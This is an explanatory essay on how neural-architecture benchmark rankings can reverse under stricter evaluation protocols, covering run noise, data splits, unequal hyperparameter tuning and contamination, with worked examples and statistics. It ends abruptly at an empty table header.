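# Why benchmark rankings of neural architectures can flip when evaluation protocols are tightened

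## What a benchmark ranking measures and when it can flip

CiteSeer is a dataset of research papers and the citations between them. On the one division of the data that earlier papers had shared, the graph attention network (GAT) scored 71.0 percent and the simpler graph convolutional network (GCN) scored 69.5. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) averaged scores over 100 random divisions, and the ranking reversed, with GCN at 71.9 percent and GAT at 71.4.

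A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Its architecture consists of its layers and how they connect. Theory seldom settles which of two architectures will work better, so researchers test them on a benchmark, which is a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring. Papers print the scores in a table, and the order in that table strongly influences which architectures other people adopt. A rank flip occurs when changing the rules of the comparison reverses the order of two architectures.

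In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt reduces the method to one trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank models on the test part. Hardt also argues that benchmarks have contributed more to the field through their rankings than through their scores. Accuracy on one dataset poorly predicts accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models has tended to carry over, at least in the image benchmarks of the 2010s. If that is right, a general fall in scores under stricter rules is fairly harmless. A flip is more serious because it undermines the part of the result that people had reason to trust.

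### From split to table

To compare architectures, researchers first divide the data into three parts. The network learns from the training set, the researchers choose settings using the validation set, and they use the test set only for the final score.

Every architecture has hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights). The researchers then tune these by training the network under several settings and keeping the one that does best on the validation part. The tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the computing power they use to try them.

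Researchers train the chosen configuration, ideally more than once with different random seeds, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, which somewhat affect the score. They then run the trained network on the test data, apply a metric such as the share of correct answers, and average the results over runs and often over several datasets. This average is the architecture's headline number, the single figure reported for it in the table.

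The evaluation protocol consists of the splits, tuning, training recipe, number of runs, metric and averaging. The training recipe covers everything used to train the network apart from its structure, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights), training length and any artificial distortion of the training images.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for testing language-model architectures. A new design and its baseline must share training text, validation data and the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units. The platform offers three levels of tuning, which take increasing amounts of compute. At the first level, the new design uses the baseline's best settings at each of five compute budgets. At the second, the researchers also try four to six model sizes per budget, and at the third they also search over the learning rate and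 batch size. They compare only finished runs, because the ranking partway through training can reverse as the learning rate decreases. Another competent team could have made several of these choices differently and might have reported different results.

### What the score belongs to

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, write the problem as a formula:

accuracy = *f*(*A*, *T*, *N*)

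Here *A* is the architecture, *T* is the training recipe with its hyperparameters, and *N* is the measurement noise, which here includes the apparent improvement from picking the best of many attempts. A table of architectures presents the result as if it depended only on *A*.

Wightman and colleagues used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier from 2015, as their test case. Its published accuracies on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, ranged from 75.2 to 79.5 percent. With a new training recipe and no change to its layers, it reached 80.4 percent. The much deeper ResNet-152 had scored 78.3 percent with an older recipe, so a table that mixed old and new results would rank ResNet-50 above it. When both are trained with the new recipe, ResNet-152 leads again, 82.0 to 80.4 percent. Such mixed tables are common because, as Wightman and colleagues point out, most papers that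 propose an architecture take the competing scores from older publications, which may have used weaker recipes.

### Tightening a protocol, and merely changing it

Tightening a protocol means changing it in a way that removes an identified source of error or unfairness, which many protocol changes don't do. Examples of tightening include keeping test answers from reaching a model and giving every architecture the same tuning budget.

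In *ProtocolMatch*, Wei, Wang and Ling (2026) trained networks to forecast small quantum systems under two protocols. In observed-history forecasting, the network receives fresh measurements after each block of predictions. In closed-loop forecasting, it continues from its own previous output. A small network that takes only the latest state as input beat a baseline that predicts no change on every dataset in observed-history forecasting. In closed-loop forecasting, its rank varied from system to system, and some of its errors became enormous. Neither protocol is stricter, because the first measures short-range accuracy and the second measures stability over a long run. A user could reasonably want either.

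With the image classifiers, it is less obvious which protocol changes count as tightening. Wightman and colleagues developed one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, with the same training length and batch size. ResNet-50 leads 79.9 to 79.6 when both networks use its recipe, and DeiT-S leads 80.4 to 79.2 when both use the other. Swapping one recipe for the other changes the protocol without tightening it, even though each version looks fair because both networks get identical treatment. Letting each architecture use the recipe developed for it does tighten the protocol, because it removes a known unfairness, and it puts DeiT-S ahead 80.4 to 79.9.

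If a ranking reverses after the evaluation protocol is tightened, the evidence no longer supports the old order. When the protocol was changed without being made stricter, both orders may be correct answers to different questions.

### Lower scores, closed gaps and reversals

Tightening an evaluation protocol often lowers scores, but even a large drop doesn't prove that the old ranking was worthless, because every score can fall without changing the order. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two language models on 89 programming tasks and then on altered versions, where familiarity with the originals would help less. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8 to 62.5. The original scores overstated how well both models handle unfamiliar tasks, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro stayed ahead.

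A stricter protocol can also close the gap between two methods. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, examined a benchmark for predicting how a user's future activity will be spread across categories such as music genres or online forums. Some methods reuse past correct answers, and others use only the raw record of activity. The benchmark released the past answers days before anyone could have known them. The researchers kept the data, splits and metric the same but withheld each answer until it could have been known. On a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions, a simple method built on past answers had led its activity-based counterpart by 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this lead shrank to 0.004. On a dataset of forum posts, the lead shrank from 0.023 to 0.001.

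On the music dataset, the same correction reversed the order, moving the method built on past answers from 0.005 ahead to 0.017 behind. These pairs differ in their input, not their architecture, so they illustrate the three outcomes but don't show how often architectures change places. A single correction can close one gap and reverse another partly because the original leads differ in size.

### The flip condition

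Let A lead B under the loose protocol by a gap *g*, so that *g* = *s*(A) − *s*(B), where *s* is the score. Tightening costs A an amount *c*(A) and B an amount *c*(B). The gap afterwards is

[*s*(A) − *c*(A)] − [*s*(B) − *c*(B)] = *g* − [*c*(A) − *c*(B)]

B leads afterwards exactly when this is negative, which means when

*c*(A) − *c*(B) > *g*

The left-hand side is the differential drop, or how much more A loses than B. If it equals *g*, A and B tie. With hypothetical scores of 84 for A and 81 for B, *g* is 3.

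| What tightening does | *c*(A) | *c*(B) | A after | B after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs both the same | 6 | 6 | 78 | 75 | 3 |
| Costs A slightly more | 6 | 5 | 78 | 76 | 2 |
| Closes the gap | 7 | 4 | 77 | 77 | 0 |
| Reverses the order | 9 | 4 | 75 | 77 | −2 |
| Raises B, leaves A alone | 0 | −4 | 84 | 85 | −1 |

The last row covers the case where a stricter protocol raises a model's score. Fairer tuning usually reverses a ranking this way, by improving an under-tuned baseline while the favorite's score stays the same.

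If every model loses the same number of points, however large, the ranking doesn't change. It also doesn't change if every model loses the same proportion of its score. If A and B each lose a tenth, their scores fall to 75.6 and 72.9. A loses more points, but the differential drop is only a tenth of the gap. The two models on the altered programming tasks came close to this pattern, losing 19 and 18 percent of their original scores. Their gap was 8.0 points, and the differential drop was 2.5.

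The average fall is therefore a poor guide to changes in the order. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) corrected a grading defect in a test of four AI agents, and overall success dropped from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. The comparison between the agents changed because they lost different amounts, which the overall fall of 28.8 points doesn't show.

Small gaps flip easily because the leader's score only has to drop slightly more than its rival's. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) prove in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* that no flip is possible if the gap exceeds the sum of the two scores' movements, whichever direction the scores move. If neither score can shift by more than 2 points, a lead of more than 4 is safe. In their audit of systems that extract facts from documents, 13 of 57 checks produced a flip, and the flips clustered among pairs that were already nearly tied. Ten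 of the 13 came from the same change to how a system decides whether a prediction is confident enough to count, so 13 in 57 is a weak guide to how common flips are in general.

### Kendall's tau

For more than two architectures it helps to have one number for how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau compares them pair by pair. Call a pair concordant if both rankings put its members in the same order and discordant if they disagree. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

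tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Identical rankings give 1 and fully reversed ones give −1. Four models make six pairs.

Qin and colleagues tested whether language models could write out benchmark questions and answers without being shown them during the test, a sign that the items had been in the training data. They then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every item the model could reproduce as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, MiMo-V2.5-Base from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3-preview-Base from 79.86 to 78.55, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base from 77.95 to 76.48.

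| Pair, original leader first | Gap before | Differential drop | Gap after | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, MiMo | 5.16 | 11.64 | −6.48 | reversed |
| ERNIE, Hy3 | 5.31 | 15.31 | −10.00 | reversed |
| ERNIE, DeepSeek | 7.22 | 15.15 | −7.93 | reversed |
| MiMo, Hy3 | 0.15 | 3.67 | −3.52 | reversed |
| MiMo, DeepSeek | 2.06 | 3.51 | −1.45 | reversed |
| Hy3, DeepSeek | 1.91 | −0.16 | 2.07 | same |

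One pair is concordant and five are discordant, so tau = (1 − 5) / 6, or about −0.67.

That result depends on a harsh rule. Marking leaked items wrong assumes that the model could not have solved them without the leak, but it surely could have solved some. If each model got back two-thirds of the points it lost, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base would narrowly rank first again. The leak is real, but its effect on the scores is somewhere between zero and the full penalty, and the ranking depends on how large it is. The four models also differ in training data and many other ways besides architecture.

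When there are no ties, the share of pairs that reverse is (1 − tau) / 2. Wang, Qu and colleagues report taus of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.46 between the old and corrected rankings on their music, forum and cryptocurrency datasets, so roughly a fifth, a sixth and a quarter of the pairs reversed.

Tau gives every pair equal weight, so it can stay high even when a ranking changes in a place readers care about. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), an updated grader reversed only 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions, a tau of about 0.94, but one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Pooling comparisons can also hide how much they differ. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) reports that changing the set of candidate answers reversed 22 of 135 pairs of methods overall, but 6 of 15 in one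 comparison on immune tissue and none in one on kidney tissue. Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A test can bring all the scores closer together without changing their order, as *EvalBuilder* (2026) notes, and tau would still be 1.

### Why the losses differ

Whether a ranking flips comes down to why one architecture should lose more than another. The usual reasons are these:

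- luck in the seed, the split or the test set, which a repeat of the experiment takes away;
- a larger tuning budget for one architecture than for its rivals;
- a training recipe, or a set of starting weights, that suits one architecture better;
- leakage that only some architectures can exploit;
- a scoring rule that gives credit for one architecture's typical mistakes;
- a choice of tasks, or a way of averaging them, that favors one architecture's strengths;
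- an advantage that holds at one model size and fades or reverses at another.

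## Chance differences between runs, data splits and test sets

When researchers train the same network repeatedly and change only the random seed, the spread of its scores is the noise floor. If the gap between two networks is small compared with that spread, their ranking can reverse when someone reruns the comparison. Scores also depend on how the examples were divided between training and testing. And because the test set is finite, one network may happen to do better on those particular examples than it would on others of the same kind.

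Adding runs, splits or test items is the plainest form of tightening, because it reduces error without changing what the benchmark measures.

### How often the worse architecture wins

Suppose that A is truly better than B by *d* points, meaning that A would lead by *d* if someone averaged over an endless number of runs. (The measured gap *g* is *d* plus luck.) Single runs scatter around each architecture's true level with a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* runs scatters less, by σ/√*n*, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). If the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability that B scores higher is

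P(B ahead) = Φ(−*d* / (σ√(2/*n*)))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With a true gap of 0.5 points and a σ of 1 point, the worse architecture wins a single-run comparison with probability 0.36. Ten runs each bring this down to 0.13.

| True gap | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
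| 1σ | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 2σ | 0.08 | 0.007 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Chance can affect the original comparison, the repeat, or both. At a true gap of 0.5σ, two laboratories that each trained both architectures once would disagree about the winner 46 percent of the time. With ten runs of each architecture, they would still disagree 23 percent of the time. The error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, and a single laboratory would need 22 runs of each architecture to reduce its chance of picking the wrong winner to 5 percent.

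### Two networks on one test set

Suppose two trained networks, A and B, answer the same 1,000 test items and disagree on 60, with A alone correct on 35 and B alone correct on 25. A leads by 10 items, or 1 percentage point. The items that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them.

If the networks were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. In general, if A alone is right on *b* items and B alone on *c*,

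*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Here *z* is 10 / 7.7, so the lead is about 1.3 standard errors. Equally good networks would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. If the networks disagreed at the same rate on a larger test set, a 1-point lead would need about 2,300 items to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

Testing two networks on the same items greatly reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores. For two networks that are each about 80 percent accurate, the standard error would be 1.8 points on separate sets of 1,000 items, but it is under 0.8 points on the shared set because difficult items lower both scores.

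This test treats the two trained networks as fixed, so it can show that this copy of A would beat this copy of B on new items, but another training run with new seeds might reverse the order. Comparing architectures requires repeated training as well as enough test items.

### Four graph networks on a hundred splits

The reversal between GCN and GAT on CiteSeer comes from an experiment that Shchur and colleagues designed to test the effect of the split. They compared four designs of graph network, which classify items using both the items' features and the links between them. The four were GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE (in three variants) and MoNet, which learns its own filters for combining neighboring items. They added five datasets to the usual three citation datasets and trained every network from 20 sets of random starting weights on each of the 100 splits, for a total of 2,000 runs per network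 and dataset.

They also ran the networks on the standard split from earlier papers and on one other random split of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the designs, with the highest in bold.

| Dataset | Network | Standard split | One other split | Mean of 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | GCN | 81.9 | **79.0** | 81.5 |
| | GAT | **82.8** | 77.9 | **81.8** |
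| | MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 81.3 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 69.5 | **68.6** | **71.9** |
| | GAT | **71.0** | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| | MoNet | 70.0 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| PubMed | GCN | **79.0** | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| | GAT | 77.0 | 69.5 | **78.7** |
| | MoNet | 77.7 | **70.7** | 78.6 |

The two single splits give different winners on all three datasets, and each gives the same winner as the 100-split average on only one. The standard split put GAT too high on CiteSeer and too low on PubMed, so it didn't consistently favor GAT.

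GCN's accuracy on PubMed fell by 9.5 points from one split to the other, while runs that differed only in their starting weights varied by about a point or less. A researcher who ran twenty seeds on the standard split would therefore have measured accuracy on that split precisely, but could not have told from those runs how much accuracy would change on another split.

Across all eight datasets, GCN had the best average rank, 2.3, among ten methods, four of which were simple baselines. MoNet and the best GraphSAGE variant followed at 2.7, and GAT came fourth at 3.6.

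Part of GAT's deficit comes from rare failures. On Amazon Photo, a dataset of products that people buy together, GAT scored below 40 percent in 138 of its 2,000 runs. Its median was close to the others', but its mean was 85.7 percent, against 91.2 for GCN. If failures are independent, a team that trained GAT ten times would see none about half the time and would report a near tie. A single failure would lower GAT's ten-run mean by at least 5 points. The swap formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The order of the two networks can also depend on whether researchers report the mean or the median.

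Shchur and colleagues tightened the tuning as well as the splits. Every network got the same optimizer, stopping rule, style of search over settings and cap on the number of weights. They kept the settings that did best on average on CORA and CiteSeer and used them everywhere. With this equal tuning, GAT still led GCN on the standard split of both datasets, so the change of winner on the other split comes from the split. They credit both the tuning and the splits for GCN's first place in the overall ranking, but they didn't run unequally tuned networks on the 100 splits, so it isn't known how much the tuning contributed. Luck with splits can hardly explain the result on an extended version of CORA, where GCN scored 62.2 percent and GAT 51.9, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.5. Perhaps the settings chosen on the smaller datasets suited GAT badly there.

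The new order on CiteSeer is also a little uncertain. GCN leads GAT by 0.5 points, and both scores have a standard deviation of 1.9. If each split counts as an independent draw, the lead is about 1.9 standard errors. The networks used the same splits, so the comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than that.

### Which source of luck is largest

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variance separately on five tasks: recognizing objects in small images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained the network 200 times, randomly varying that source and holding the rest fixed.

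Resampling the data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order in which the network saw the examples. When the search for good hyperparameters was repeated 20 times with each of three common methods, chance in the search caused about as much variance as the starting weights. Much of the data effect seems to come from the finite test set. On the three tasks scored as classification, the spread was close to what coin-toss statistics predict, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) for an accuracy *p* on *m* items. At 80 percent accuracy, that is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 items and 0.4 with 10,000.

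Many papers repeat only the starting weights, which is the cheapest thing to vary. Runs that share a split and a set of hyperparameters also share whatever luck came with them, so their scores are correlated. If *V* is the variance of one run and ρ the average correlation between runs, the variance of a mean of *k* runs is

*V*/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) ρ*V*

As *k* grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρ*V*. With ρ at 0.5, ten runs leave 55 percent of the original variance and a hundred runs leave 50.5 percent. Bouthillier and colleagues found that on the task where repeating runs with new starting weights worked best, many such repeats were worth only about two fully independent ones. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search, including the data splits, did much better on most tasks. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they also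 redid the search each time.

They then simulated researchers comparing one run of each method and accepting a new one only if its lead matched the average published improvement, about 2σ on these tasks. This rule missed about 75 percent of the methods that were meaningfully better. It also accepted about 10 percent of those that were no better, and these false acceptances later show up as ranking flips.

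A published 2σ lead is probably less safe than the table above suggests. In the table, the worse architecture has an 8 percent chance of winning when the true gap is 2σ. Published gaps are measured, and the selection of results for publication favors lucky ones, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

### How many runs

The number of runs needed to rank two architectures depends on the size of the gap in their performance. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two small networks to find and pick up a ball in a walled grid they could only partly see. One was an LSTM, which carries information from step to step, and the other had no memory. Over 30 seeds, the LSTM succeeded in 84.0 percent of test episodes and the memory-free network in 58.9 percent. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one.

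Such a gap is safe with far fewer runs. Smaller ones aren't, because scores within each architecture had a standard deviation of more than 8 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of seeds is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *V* / *d*²

where *V* is now the variance of the gap from seed to seed. That works out at 3 seeds for a gap of 20 points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5. Each halving of the gap roughly quadruples the work.

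Training both architectures on the same seeds did little to reduce this variation. The reported interval implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 12 points across seeds, which is what two unrelated sets of runs would have given. Bouthillier and colleagues had expected this for starting weights, since the same seed does not produce matching weights in two different architectures. But they do recommend pairing on data splits, so that both architectures are tested on the same easy or difficult data.

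More training runs don't always help most. Reveron-Fonseca replayed each trained network three times on the same grids, which cut the number of seeds needed for a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from training. Replaying mattered more for a cruder measure, whether a network had "acquired" the task. It changed the result for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and averaging three replays cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46. For a claim about grids outside the fixed test set, the study had too few grids, and estimating the gap to within 5 points would have taken 178 seeds instead of 21.

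Repeating the experiment showed that the LSTM's lead was real, but not what caused it. In a further experiment with longer training, a memory-free network of the same size came within 3.3 points of the LSTM when it received the current time step as an input.

### How many test items

Recent work on test-set size mostly concerns finished language models, which are not retrained, so chance differences come mainly from the test items. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) found that 25 questions from a broad knowledge test were too few to preserve the order of most pairs of models with 8 billion weights, and that similar models often needed as many as 250. In apparent contrast, *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) found that samples of 25 from a set of 200 reworded school mathematics problems ordered 92 percent of model pairs as the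 full set did.

Most of the difference comes from which models were compared. Yauney and colleagues compared models of one size, whereas the five models in *CleanScore* scored anywhere from 43 to 80 percent on the mathematics problems, and a few dozen items can separate models whose scores are far apart.

Ranking every model correctly is much harder than ordering most pairs correctly. With 100 mathematics problems, Opoku and Banahene got the same order as the full set for 97 percent of model pairs, but the same ranking of all five models only 62 percent of the time. With 100 science questions, the figures were 94 and 49 percent. On each benchmark, two of the models were only 1 point apart, and swapping two adjacent models is enough to make the full ranking wrong.

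These samples overlap with the set they are compared with, which accounts for some of the agreement. A sample of half the items is still informative, because the difference in scores between a random half and the whole set has the same variance as the difference between the whole set and an unlimited supply of similar items. The 62 percent is therefore a rough estimate of how often 200 problems would put these five models in their true order.

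*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a knowledge test of 899 questions. In a preliminary run, rankings of the top ten models on random halves of the questions agreed with the full ranking at an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means that about one pair of models in eighteen switched order. The leader kept first place in 94 percent of the samples. The test could not separate models less than about 2 points apart, so much of the middle of the table was effectively tied.

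*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that rankings of AI agents based on 15 tasks per benchmark had an average Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.932 with the full ranking, rising to 0.976 with 30 tasks. The paper notes that this shows small samples retain the information in the full ranking, but not whether the full ranking is valid.

A large ranking can change little when it is rerun with new random seeds. *ArtifactArena* (2026) took the best design from each of 21 language models and replayed the tournament between these designs on new seeds. Of the 210 pairs, 201 kept their order, seven reversed and two became ties. Each pair played 22 matches per tournament, which averages out much of the luck within a match. The models didn't produce new designs for the replay, so it couldn't detect luck in the design stage.

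### The best of several attempts

Luck is as likely to help one architecture as the other, unless researchers choose which result to report by its score. Suppose a team tries ten equally good variants of a new architecture, runs each once and publishes the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the ten will be too high by 1.54σ on average, a bias known as the winner's curse.

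A baseline that the team ran once gets no such bonus. If it is as good as the variants, the best of the ten will beat it with probability 10/11, since each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest. When someone reruns the winning variant with new seeds, its chance of beating the baseline falls to one half. In terms of the flip condition, the new architecture has a differential drop of 1.5σ even though no single measurement was wrong. With a σ of 1 point, a baseline that is truly 0.5 points better would at first appear about 1 point worse.

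The bonus is smaller when the variants differ in quality, because the winner is then more likely to be a better variant than a lucky one. It grows with the number of attempts, from 0.56σ for the best of two to 2.5σ for the best of a hundred. Automated architecture search involves the most attempts. In *NATS-Bench*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained 15,625 candidate designs for the repeating unit of an image classifier. The best of that many equally good candidates would appear nearly 4σ better than it was. They trained candidates with several seeds and kept the validation and test images separate, which removes the bonus as long as nobody chooses again after seeing the test scores.

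Researchers can also select among results after training. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained one image generator with 25 seeds and generated ten sets of images from each trained copy. Each set was scored by FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. The copy with the best single score was not the copy with the best average, so reporting the best of ten scores instead of the mean could change how systems rank.

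Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found the same problem when developers search for the best prompt for a language model. The winning prompt's score on the items used in the search can be too high, and correcting for this sometimes changed whether the tuned prompt appeared to beat the default. They argue that evaluations should estimate how well the whole procedure, searching for a prompt and then deploying the winner, would perform on fresh data. Two architectures can differ on that measure simply because one team searched for longer.

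## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

Repeating runs averages out luck, but it doesn't correct for poor hyperparameters used in every run. People who develop a new architecture try many settings, but they often compare it with a baseline's old score or run the baseline with settings chosen for another dataset. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, call heavier tuning of the new design "nearly unavoidable during model development". The new architecture's lead then reflects better tuning as well as better structure.

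One neglected hyperparameter in time-series forecasting is the input length, the number of past steps a network receives. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that many papers fix it at 96 without giving a reason. Abdelmalak and colleagues describe one method, IRPA, whose developers tried input lengths of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 for their own network but kept every baseline at 96.

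Readers can seldom check how much tuning each model received. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) surveyed fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10 percent reported the number of trials (training runs with different settings) and only 8 percent reported the ranges searched.

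Dodge and colleagues also estimated how many random hyperparameter trials were needed to match published scores. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a simple word-overlap baseline needed about 2 trials and the dataset creators' own network needed about 20. With a larger budget, every model clearly beat its published score, and which model ranked first depended on the budget. BiDAF, a question-answering network, needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, to match its published score, and the original paper mentioned no such search.

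### The best score after *n* trials

Suppose that researchers draw settings at random, and let *F*(*v*) be the probability that one random setting scores *v* or less on the validation data. The best of *n* trials is at most *v* only if all *n* are, which has probability *F*(*v*)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

E[best of *n*] = Σ *v* · [*F*(*v*)ⁿ − *F*⁻(*v*)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the possible scores and *F*⁻(*v*) is the probability of scoring strictly below *v*.

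In a hypothetical comparison, architecture A scores 80 at every hyperparameter setting, while architecture B scores 84 at a quarter of its settings and 70 at the rest. After n independent random trials, B's expected best score is 84 − 14 × (3/4)ⁿ.

| Trials | A's expected best | B's expected best | Chance that B has found a good setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 73.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 80 | 76.1 | 44% |
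| 3 | 80 | 78.1 | 58% |
| 4 | 80 | 79.6 | 68% |
| 5 | 80 | 80.7 | 76% |
| 10 | 80 | 83.2 | 94% |
| 20 | 80 | 84.0 | over 99% |

B overtakes A on average at the fifth trial, but it wins more often than not from the third. The average lags because a failed search leaves B 10 points behind A, while a successful one puts it only 4 points ahead. After four trials, either A or B can therefore be defended as better, even when both get the same budget.

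Suppose A's inventors give A twenty tuning trials and B only one. A's expected lead is then 6.5 points. If someone else gives B twenty trials as well, B's expected score rises by 10.5 points while A's stays the same, so the ranking reverses and B's expected lead is 4 points.

Unlike a gain from the winner's curse, B's 84 is real and would survive new seeds. An actual search produces some of each.

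Dodge and colleagues found that the ranking of two models depended on how many hyperparameter settings they tried. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear method, and a convolutional network to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, using 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 settings, and the convolutional network did after that. The best accuracy was 39.8 percent for logistic regression and 40.5 percent for the convolutional network.

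Dodge and colleagues drew these curves by using the scores they had already observed in place of the unknown *F*, which requires no extra training. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this estimate is biased, usually downwards, and derives an unbiased one. The bias can change a ranking. Someone who ran B five times and estimated its expected best of five this way would get 78.6 on average instead of the true 80.7, and would place B below A. The bias becomes small when there are many more trials than *n*.

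### An older network overtakes its successors

LSTMs date from 1997, and by 2017 newer recurrent networks had overtaken them on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text on which networks predict the next word. Melis and colleagues retested the LSTM against two of these networks: the recurrent highway network (RHN), which passes its state through several layers at every word, and NAS, which was designed by an automated search.

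The table compares the best earlier results for networks of 24 to 28 million weights with the tuned results at 24 million. Results are given as perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 corresponds to guessing evenly among 60 words. For a fixed number of weights, an automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the dropout rates (how often training randomly switches off parts of the network) and a few other settings.

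| Architecture | Earlier published perplexity | After tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Its lead over NAS is small, at 1.4 perplexity points, but it exceeds the 1.0 gap that Melis and colleagues regard as reliable. Retraining with new seeds moved scores by about 0.4.

Tuning wasn't the only change. For example, the new versions could include an extra layer that compresses the output, which helped some of the shallow networks. Melis and colleagues also couldn't rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, though they thought it likelier that the RHN's developers had already tuned it more thoroughly. Some support comes from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity and colleagues, 2017), in which a plain LSTM, trained independently with a different optimizer,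 reached 57.3.

Reusing hyperparameters tuned on a different dataset can change a ranking. Earlier papers had applied settings that worked on Penn Treebank to Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did this with their LSTM, it got a perplexity of 76.3, worse than both the RHN (75.6) and NAS (69.8), which had each been tuned on Wikitext-2. When they tuned the LSTM on Wikitext-2 as well, it reached 65.9 and beat both.

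The result was weaker on a third dataset, where networks predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. The LSTM and the RHN tied, and a published RHN score was slightly better than either, though Melis and colleagues had trained for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's developers.

Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials, even with a tuner that uses earlier trials to choose later ones. When every hyperparameter stayed within a window around its best value, roughly a fifth as wide as its full range, most settings came within 3 points of the best perplexity. Results worsened quickly outside that region. With six hyperparameters, the region fills about 0.2⁶ of the search space, or 1 part in 15,625. Unless there are other good regions, a few dozen random trials would almost certainly miss the good settings. A 3-point difference is already larger than the gap between the LSTM and NAS.

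### The Long-Range Graph Benchmark

Sometimes a dozen tuning trials are enough to change a ranking. Dwivedi and colleagues introduced the Long-Range Graph Benchmark in 2022 to collect tasks where the answer depends on nodes that lie far apart in a graph. GCN and its relatives pass information between neighbors, one step per layer. A graph transformer lets each node draw on all the others directly, so it should do well on these tasks, and in the first results it did. The benchmark limits every network to 500,000 weights. This controls for size but not for tuning, and later papers often copied the original baseline scores.

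Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, retuned GCN, two similar networks and the graph transformer GPS under the same limit. They started from a default configuration, varied one hyperparameter at a time, and then tried the best values together. Their listed ranges imply about 12 configurations for GCN and 14 for GPS. They trained each configuration once, then did four final runs of the best one with different seeds.

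The two Peptides tasks use graphs of small protein-like molecules. Networks predict a molecule's functions in Peptides-func and its structural properties in Peptides-struct. In the other two tasks in the table, networks label regions of images, which the benchmark represents as graphs of small patches. GatedGCN is a relative of GCN that learns how much weight to give each neighbor.

| Task and measure | GCN, before → after | GatedGCN, before → after | GPS, before → after |
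|---|---|---|---|
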